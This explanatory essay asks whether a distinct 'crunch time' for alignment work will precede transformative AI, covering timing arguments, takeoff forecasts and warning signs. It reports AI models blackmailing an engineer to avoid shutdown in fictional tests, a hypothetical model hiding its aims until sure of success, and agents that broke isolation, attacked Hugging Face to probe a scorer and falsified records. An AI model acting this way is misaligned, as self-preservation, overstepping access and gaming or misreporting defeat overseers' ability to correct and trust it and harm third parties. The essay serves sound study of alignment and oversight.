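# Will there be a distinct "crunch time" for AI alignment before transformative AI?

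## What "crunch time" means and why later safety work might count for more

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of that work is meant to prepare for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and beyond that for superintelligence, which would be far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and they disagree about whether it would take days, months or years.

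Crunch time, also called "the window", is a late period before transformative AI or superintelligence when safety work is worth much more than it was earlier. People who expect such a period have much more reason than those who don't to hold back some of their effort, or to put it into things that will help later.

### Three uses of the phrase

The broadest use goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In January 2010 a reader asked him whether an intelligent person could legitimately do anything except work on AI or earn money to fund that work. "This is crunch time for the entire human species," he replied, according to the *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*. He compared it to the hour before a final exam, and thought it might last a decade, or 30 years. In this sense humanity was already in crunch time in 2010, and the phrase implies nothing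 about whether an hour of research will achieve more in 2030 than it did then. (Yudkowsky has in fact argued against a useful late window.)

Eli Tyre, who writes about rationality and AI safety, used the phrase more narrowly in 2021. He had heard people claim that most alignment work will happen in the last few years or months before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), when researchers will know what the dangerous systems look like and can experiment on closely related ones. Tyre called this period "final crunch time" to distinguish it from Yudkowsky's. He thought alignment research in 2021 was mostly theoretical because some researchers believed that patches for obvious failures were unlikely to generalise fully, and because nobody had powerful systems to experiment on anyway. At least the second reason would eventually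 no longer apply. So if the claim was right, the main job in 2021 was to make sure that whoever would be working at the end had access to the leading AI systems, had already done the background reading, and had practice at learning new tools quickly.

Tyre later regretted the wording because readers dropped the "final" and missed Yudkowsky's point that the exam was already close. He considered rewriting the post around "the AI endgame", but he thought that suggested the closing moves of a grand strategy, and he meant something more like a frantic scramble.

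Zach Stein-Perlman uses "crunch time" to mean a period shortly before critical systems arrive when alignment research is much more productive. His post *Slowing AI* lists what might change as those systems get close. More powerful models would help with the research, and researchers would know better what the critical models will look like. Labs could also take on the "alignment tax", whatever extra it takes to make a system safe, because the system would exist. Other changes on his list would make that time less valuable. More people would be trying to influence events, so each would have less effect, and the world might be changing much faster. He concludes that, roughly speaking, time near the arrival of critical systems is more valuable, though how much more is unclear even for any one goal.

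Tyre's phrase refers only to a period of time. If transformative AI comes, there will be a last year before it. Stein-Perlman's phrase also implies that research goes much better during that year, which could turn out to be false.

### Do the important decisions bunch together?

*What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, a post from January 2023, defines crunch time in terms of decisions instead of research. Many decisions affect how transformative AI turns out, such as whether to release a model, which technique to pursue, what to make public, and what a law requires. They vary in importance and in how easy they are to influence, which also depends on who is trying. If the important decisions that can still be influenced are concentrated in some period, that period is crunch time. Nobody knows whether such a period exists. Influence might instead decline gradually as AI systems take over more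 of what people do.

Where there is a bunch, the concept is useful because many people can use it as a shared signal for when to stop improving their position and start acting directly. Under a related definition based only on that switch, crunch time begins when direct effects matter more than investment in planning better later. *P₂B*, an essay on planning, describes this kind of investment, which includes gathering information, resources and allies.

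Waiting is harder to justify if there are several crunch times. A funder who saves everything for the last one does nothing during the others, and an early one may limit what is possible later by settling which labs lead or which training methods everyone uses. It would then make sense to keep some money in reserve, but not all of it.

The largest cluster of important decisions may already be over. One commenter on the 2023 post gave the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as an example of a decision that matters. If choices from around that time fixed the course of AI development, people who have been saving their effort since then have already missed the best time to use it, and they may never find out.

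How long crunch time lasts also matters. In five years people can retrain, run experiments and found organisations, but in one day they can only use a plan that somebody has already written. Finished work is therefore the useful thing to have saved for a one-day crunch time, and finishing work early conflicts with the case for waiting.

In some scenarios, only a single lab knows that crunch time has begun. Its staff can treat it like any other crunch time, but everyone else who is saving their effort for that period has no signal to start and probably no way to contribute. Even without secrecy, the signal may never be clear. A person's probability that crunch time has begun could jump from 5% to 65% in a week, or it could hover at 48% indefinitely. The 2023 post's writer had seen no work on what concrete signs would mark the start.

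*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assigns each period a rough share of importance, using figures that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, endorsed in conversation. The writer then multiplies each share by a guess at how much difference a person's work makes if the critical events fall in that period, and rescales the results to total 100%.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
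| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The multipliers reflect an expectation that in early scenarios, fewer people will be working on the problem and it will be easier to see where to direct effort. They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the writer admits that they may be quite wrong. But they matter a lot, because applying them moves the largest share from after 2036, based on importance alone, to before 2029.

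The unweighted shares don't show much of a spike, but this is weak evidence against a crunch time because they average over futures with different dates. Even if every possible future had one sharp six-month spike, the average would be smooth if that spike could fall anywhere between 2027 and 2045. A planner who can't tell which future is coming still has to work from the smooth average.

The last year before transformative AI could also be full of important decisions without alignment research becoming any more productive. In that case, it would make sense to save political influence for that year, but there would be no point in saving research effort for it.

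### Ord's argument about the timing of labour

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. His reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how best to address it. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that policy would have worked better, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

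Against this he set four reasons to act early:

- Course setting: a group heading in the wrong direction gains more from turning the sooner it turns.
- Self-improvement: a person who trains early has longer to use the training, and the same goes for an organisation that fixes its inefficiencies.
- Growth: early work can produce more labour later. Money in the bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Movement building does better, and Ord thought one early hour of it could "very well" yield a hundred hours later, with the warning that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.
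- Serial depth: some work has stages that must follow one another, as each storey of a skyscraper rests on the one below.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, since the examples he knew from business ran to a couple of years at most.

The resulting advice was to start with movement building and course setting, then gather flexible resources such as money and influence, and leave specialist technical work for last. Ord still valued some early research for its side effects, because it can show whether a risk is real, win academic respect for the subject, and keep a young movement from becoming too abstract to hold together.

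Ord's multipliers are all judgements, not measurements, and they depend on roughly human-level AI being decades away. He cited a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, in which the median date for a 50% chance of such AI was 2040. Among respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers, the median was 2050, so the two dates left 25 to 35 years.

The horizon has since shrunk. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. His bar is higher than the survey's, since he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. He described it to Robert Wiblin (2026) as "the deadline for alignment".

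With twelve years to the median, growth has much less time to compound. A movement that grows by 20% a year (an illustrative rate) becomes about 95 times larger in 25 years but only about 9 times larger in 12, so Ord's hundred hours would shrink to about nine. Nearsightedness is presumably less of a problem too, because researchers can now study systems that may be direct predecessors of the dangerous ones, while in 2014 nobody had built a large language model of the present kind. So the case for working early to build the movement and the case for waiting until the problem is clearer are both weaker than they were, and it isn't obvious which has weakened more.

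Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, puts far more weight on serial depth than Ord did. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), he grants that some work can only happen late, since nobody can write tests for code that doesn't exist yet. But he argues that researchers near the end will be short of time, because if they hold off deploying AGI, someone less careful probably won't. Adding staff won't fully solve this, since ten times as many people rarely finish a job ten times faster. Byrnes expects conceptual research to take years, and persuading the rest of the field may take years more. If he is right, much of alignment research has to start before crunch time, because no plausible window would be long enough to complete it.

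### When waiting pays

A small calculation shows how much rides on the window. Nobody can literally store an hour, so "saving" one means turning it into something that keeps, such as money, training or a position inside a lab. Let an hour of direct safety work now be worth 1. Let a saved hour be worth *v* if a usable window comes and *u* if it never does, and let *p* be the chance of a usable window. Saving wins if

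*p·v* + (1 − *p*)*·u* > 1.

If *v* = 10 and *u* = 0, saving is better whenever *p* is above 10%. These values are illustrative, though the 10 matches Ord's guess about early research. The 10% threshold seems low, but it depends on both values. If work in the window is worth only three times as much as work now, *p* has to exceed a third. If *v* is 10 but the saved hour keeps half its value even without a window, because the money or the skill is useful anyway, the threshold drops to about 5%. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies the same logic to the choice between early and late dates for AGI, weighing the probability of each scenario by the impact of work within it.

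The formula ignores the possibility that work done now might make work in the window better, which could reverse the answer. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two models of a period when AI systems do most of the alignment research. In the additive model, there is a fixed amount of research to get through, and the human share from earlier years is small compared with what the AI systems will contribute. In the multiplicative model, people have to direct and judge the AI systems' output, so whatever they understand beforehand multiplies all of it, by a factor of ten, he suggests.

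In the example, suppose an hour of work now is worth 1 immediately and a further *m* if the window comes. With *u* = 0, saving is better only if *p* exceeds 1/(*v* − *m*). For *v* = 10 and *m* = 5, this threshold doubles to 20%. If *m* is 9 or more, no probability is high enough. If *m* is larger than *v*, a likelier window strengthens the case for doing research before it opens.

It is also easy to set *p* too high. It isn't the chance that transformative AI arrives and has a last year before it. It is the chance of a window that people can use, and for that four things must hold:

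1. Precursor systems, the ones that come shortly before the dangerous ones, resemble them closely enough for lessons to carry over.
2. The people who have been saving effort notice the window while it is open. Stein-Perlman remarks that many of the late advantages depend on this, and Ord thinks the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to lift "until the events are upon us".
3. The window lasts long enough for them to spend what they saved.
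4. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, can do useful work in it. Byrnes imagines a researcher who has a nearly finished AGI that reproducibly deceives people, and who still doesn't know how to fix it, or who finds that the fix is to start again from scratch.

If someone gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, *p* is about 6%, which is too low to justify waiting when *v* = 10 and *u* = 0. If they give each premise a 70% chance, *p* is 24%, which is well above the 10% threshold but only slightly above the 20% one.

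## Whether earlier systems will teach the right lessons and give warning

A window for alignment work is useful only if precursor systems resemble the dangerous ones closely enough to learn from, and if people notice the window while it is open. Researchers were arguing about whether the resemblance would be close enough years before they had any systems to test this on.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on precursor systems

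In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the world well before anyone built a superintelligence. He reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so a slightly less intelligent AI should come before an incredibly intelligent one and would already speed up economic growth almost as much. Specifically, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, researchers will have powerful systems to study before the most dangerous ones exist. Christiano still expected the transition to take only a few years, and thought an unprepared world could easily mishandle it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents him as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued for gradual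 progress a decade earlier.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample. Chimpanzee brains are only about three times smaller than human ones, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, while AI developers work directly to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. He conceded that nuclear weapons were a big exception to the usual pattern.

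In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors, but not that they would have nearly the same effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but no use as a power source. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights might likewise have far less than 95% of the final system's impact.

One of his examples is about safety lessons, which matter more for crunch time than economic output does. Suppose an AI can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It expects to get caught if it misbehaves, so it does nothing suspicious. A slightly better system is certain that it can hide everything, so it misbehaves. The two systems are almost identical technically, but anyone who had studied the first would have seen only good behaviour, and its operators might even have been pleased with it.

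Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a related danger in 2022 as the "sharp left turn". An AI's abilities begin to work across many new domains at once, but whatever kept it aligned in the old domains does not carry over. Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin", from the same year, argues that engineers could not learn from such a failure as they normally do, because the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides history into the time before AI can overpower humanity and the time after. They argue that alignment methods can be tested only in the first period but have to work in the second.

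Even if Christiano is right about growth, this worry would remain. Earlier systems might be useful, profitable and widespread and still not show the failure that matters, because it depends on an ability they don't quite have.

### How AI companies rely on gradual progress

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump sharply relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort. If so, the company can test its safety methods on each new system and find the flaws before they become severe. But the assumption doesn't limit how fast capabilities grow over calendar time. If AI systems took over research and multiplied the effort going into it, development could pass through the same series of small steps in weeks.

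Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety research needs frontier models (the most capable ones available). Some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are close to human level, and some safety methods, such as having models criticise each other's answers, only work if the models are good enough. This argument assumes less continuity than DeepMind's, because it only requires that researchers learn more from frontier models than from weaker ones.

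OpenAI changed its mind about whether AGI would arrive at a single moment. In 2019 it held back the full GPT-2, an early language model, partly as practice for that moment. In 2025 it wrote that it now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. This view supports iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models and correcting problems as they turn up. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outside attempt to make the best case for a view like OpenAI's, found that case stronger than expected. Part of the case is that a year during takeoff is worth more to safety than a year before it, which is close to the idea of crunch time.

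All three companies have a commercial interest in the premise, because it lets them keep building AI. That is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the premise false.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for slowing down on the grounds that current models resemble future ones enough to learn from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have done so little with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

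His comparison is probably too harsh on 2023. In an interview with the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin lists topics she had raised on the programme two and a half years earlier, including monitoring a model's written reasoning and the risk that training against bad behaviour teaches models to hide it. Both later became major research subjects. So people could identify some of the right problems early, even if they couldn't yet do many of the experiments. Amodei's claim that there is more to study now is better supported, but it is less clear how much of it will apply to the next systems.

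### What carries over in alignment training

Anthropic's work on "agentic misalignment" offers a partial test. The company found that its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would fix this and also improve behaviour in other situations.

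They began with the obvious method, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in dilemmas much like those in the test. This only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

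Training on very different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, produced the same improvement. It took 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) instead of about 85 million, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Similar gains persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

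So lessons can carry over between situations that don't look alike. But the original failure suggests that a change in what AI can do can also break a safety method. Kutasov and colleagues think it happened largely because Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. That was enough while people mainly used the models to chat, but not once the models began using tools and acting on their own. Anthropic could fix the problem because a blackmail attempt in a fictional test does no damage, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect failures to stop being harmless.

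Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about AI behaviour partway through its development. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a method can work at one company and fail at another even without a large gap in capability between their models.

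Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading that reasoning has been one of the main ways to catch misbehaviour, so a method that worked well on weaker systems may be becoming less effective.

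This evidence doesn't settle what happens at a capability jump, because the experiments mostly change the situation while keeping the model's capability about the same. A closer test would take a training method that works on one model and check whether it still works, unchanged, on a much stronger one. Anthropic has used its new methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Even a good result wouldn't rule out the concealment in Yudkowsky's example, because a well-aligned model and one hiding its aims could get the same score.

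The further apart two systems are, the less the earlier one probably resembles the later one. Current evidence gives some reason to expect lessons to carry over from one model to the next, with adjustments, but much less reason to expect them to carry over across several generations at once. A lot therefore depends on the size of the gap between the last system people have time to study and the first one whose mistakes they can't undo.

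### Fire alarms and warning shots

Even if the right systems exist, people who have been saving their effort need to know when to use it. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that they would get no clear signal. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Only 10% reported it when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups made up of three students and no actors, nobody reported it, even when they were coughing.

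Yudkowsky's explanation was that people were afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected advanced AI to produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that would work like a fire alarm, because every sign would be open to dispute.

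Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see transformative AI coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Since a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, everyone outside the leading project is likely to be even more surprised. These cases are hand-picked, as Yudkowsky partly acknowledged by noting that other people said "fifty years" and were right. He argued that both kinds of forecast felt the same to the people making them.

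Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that fire alarms are a poor model of how societies respond to risk. The students had a few minutes and hardly spoke, whereas people who disagree about AI have years to publish evidence and argue, and can change their minds one at a time. She also doubted that embarrassment explained as much as Yudkowsky thought.

Events since then give some support to both of them. It is no longer embarrassing to say that AGI is close, as Grace's account would allow, but people still don't share an understanding of what that implies. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel of ten on which seven or eight people thought AI would probably be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the ten also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she asked about the tension, people retreated to a much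 weaker definition of AGI. Persuasion is also gradual, so most of it would have to happen before a short window opened.

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that gives evidence of a larger danger. Unlike a fire alarm, it may leave people disagreeing about what it means or thinking it doesn't concern them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating AI agents on hacking tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep separate found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.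 About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had found them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained small falsifications.

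The incident also bears on whether earlier systems will resemble later ones. Yudkowsky's 95% concealer would have behaved well until it was sure of success. These agents acted while they were still easy to catch, so at least some precursors do show alarming behaviour before they can get away with it. But these agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer, and a later system trying to fool people might be more careful. Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident was a major warning shot and could be the last one so clear.

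Some people did change course. Amodei says the attack and AI's growing role in building its successors convinced him that AI companies must slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar motives could do catastrophic damage. Lindsey's team had been moving towards immediate safety work over the past year, and he gives real cyberattacks by AI systems as one reason.

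But the attack didn't work as a fire alarm. Amodei noted that it was easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal and it could look like one company's failure. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July evaluation.

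Understanding the attack also took time. The full reports did not come out until 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. Cotra had begun the investigation believing that a few agents had tried to steal answers. METR then called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators would need enough access to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for its origins. A six-week delay would be tolerable if the window lasts years, but it would take up half of a three-month window.

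### Indicators from inside the companies

Outsiders could watch for signs that AI is speeding up its own development instead of waiting for an incident. Cotra proposed several such signs in the 80,000 Hours interview, and she wants companies to publish them because a small government office might not interpret them quickly enough or persuade others to act. She thinks a public conversation like the one about Covid would be needed, and that it would help if a well-known sceptic looked at the data and changed their mind.

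Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers some of the same topics. It measures how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures.

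| Cotra's proposed indicator | Closest match in Anthropic's measures |
| --- | --- |
| Best internal benchmark scores every three months, even without a product launch | None |
| Share of code changes that AI mostly writes and mostly reviews | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads: under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Observed speed of research progress | None |
| Most worrying cases of misaligned behaviour inside the company | Share of agent actions that live monitoring blocked: about 0.002% of more than a billion in August |

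"Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but it at least collaborated with staff on more than 90% of it. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

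The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may look sudden partly because of how the categories are drawn. If a lot of work was just below the boundary between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement would have moved much of it across. The share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed, because research can still be held up by the parts that people do. Claude is also grading itself, which is a reason to be cautious about the figures.

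Amodei, who can see far more than the published figures, says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. A sceptic could accept the 26% and still disagree with him, since nobody has established what percentage would show that an intelligence explosion had begun. Cotra thinks benchmarks alone won't persuade anyone, because models keep reaching the top score without becoming an obvious threat. She would put most trust in a company seeing its own researchers make discoveries faster than before. She calls that a very clear but very late signal, and imagines that superintelligence might then be 6, 12 or 18 months away.

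## How long the window would last and whether AI could do the alignment work

Noticing the window helps only if it lasts long enough for people to get much done. Its length depends mainly on how fast AI can improve AI.

### How takeoff models produce a length

Takeoff models usually start from the point where AI systems do most or all AI research. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, and that research produces better algorithms. But the systems find the easy improvements first, so each gain takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and slows down if it doesn't.

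Tom Davidson and others at Forethought express this balance as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling in efficiency takes four months. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before, and ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take about 13 months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes four months and ten take 40 months. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer than the last and ten take about eight years. These values are illustrative, but they show how people who agree on the mechanism can disagree by years about how long the window would last.

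*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses a model like the middle case, in which capability improves at a rate proportional to its current level (d*C*/d*t* = *kC*) and so grows exponentially. Lermen notes that slow experiments, limited data or a hardware shortage could break this pattern.

Computing power is probably the most important of these limits. A hundred times as many AI researchers won't make discoveries a hundred times as fast if they all share the same chips for their experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises the possibility that chip factories or energy supply will limit the pace of progress, although the company thinks a stall is unlikely. A shortage would make the window much longer if it came after AI had become good at safety research but before AI was uncontrollable.

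### Most published estimates are around a year

The best-known fast-takeoff scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In it, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered that the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

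Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Davidson and Tom Houlden were more cautious, using a 2025 model to estimate about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. The length of the window also depends on how many years' worth of progress lie between automated research and superintelligence.

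Forecasts shifted sharply in November 2026, after the publication of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

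Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

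In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a default path in which a superintelligence that nobody could control arrives about 12 months after AI research is automated. At the time, she expected AI to beat top experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. After the METR report, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, told Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

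| Source | Start | End | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | About a year |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, at 65% of that pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | About a year and a half |
| Cotra, in 80,000 Hours | Automated AI research | Uncontrollable superintelligence | About 12 months |
| Davidson's toy model, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a year, if software progress alone can drive an explosion |
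| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Under a year, if acceleration compounds |
| Christiano, in Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One-in-three chance of a year or less |

The estimates that start in November 2026 include any time before AI research is fully automated, so under those forecasts the time from automation to superintelligence could be only a few months. But AI may be useful for alignment well before it can replace every researcher. If so, the window for using it may already be open.

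The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these forecasters discuss each other's work and the November estimates rely heavily on one report about one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen, and that a plan is bad if it fails when the crucial events come later than 2027.

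### The case for decades of gradual change

Some people doubt there will be a distinct window because they don't expect an explosion. Cotra describes the view of many mainstream economists, who see AI as the latest in a series of technologies that have kept growth in rich countries at about 2% a year. Electricity and computers changed a great deal without sharply raising that rate. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will take decades, because people and institutions adopt even very capable tools slowly. If so, people will have many chances to learn and correct mistakes, and little reason to save their effort for a single crucial year.

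In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a panel's forecasts of when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). These dates are hard to reconcile with superintelligence in 2027. But a late takeoff could still be fast, with a one-year window opening in 2049, for example. AI could also automate AI research long before it outperformed people in every other office job.

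The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. It included superforecasters, who have a poor recent record on AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A year and a half of underestimates is weak evidence about 2050, but it is a reason to doubt that these groups would see a fast takeoff coming.

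Other sceptics suspect that the companies' predictions are a sales pitch. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote of a "'recursive self-improvement' hype train", Scientific American reported. The suspicion is reasonable, but an outside assessment also found real acceleration, which makes the predictions harder to dismiss entirely.

### The plan to have AI do alignment research

A year isn't long for humans to do alignment research, especially if Byrnes is right that the conceptual work alone takes years. The leading companies therefore hope to have AI do much of the research.

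In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (quoted in Lermen) and run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the central technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

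After the team ended, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all still expect to give AI a growing role in their safety work, although some are clearer than others about expecting a specific crunch time. Each generation of AI systems would help to align and control the next. Christiano is less confident. He thinks better training and grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

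Cotra thinks the plan only makes sense if AI becomes very useful for safety research before it becomes uncontrollable or creates unacceptable risks. People also have to notice as this window approaches, and it has to last at least six months or a year even without a drastic slowdown. If AI went from roughly human-level to superintelligent within days or weeks, probably nobody would notice in time.

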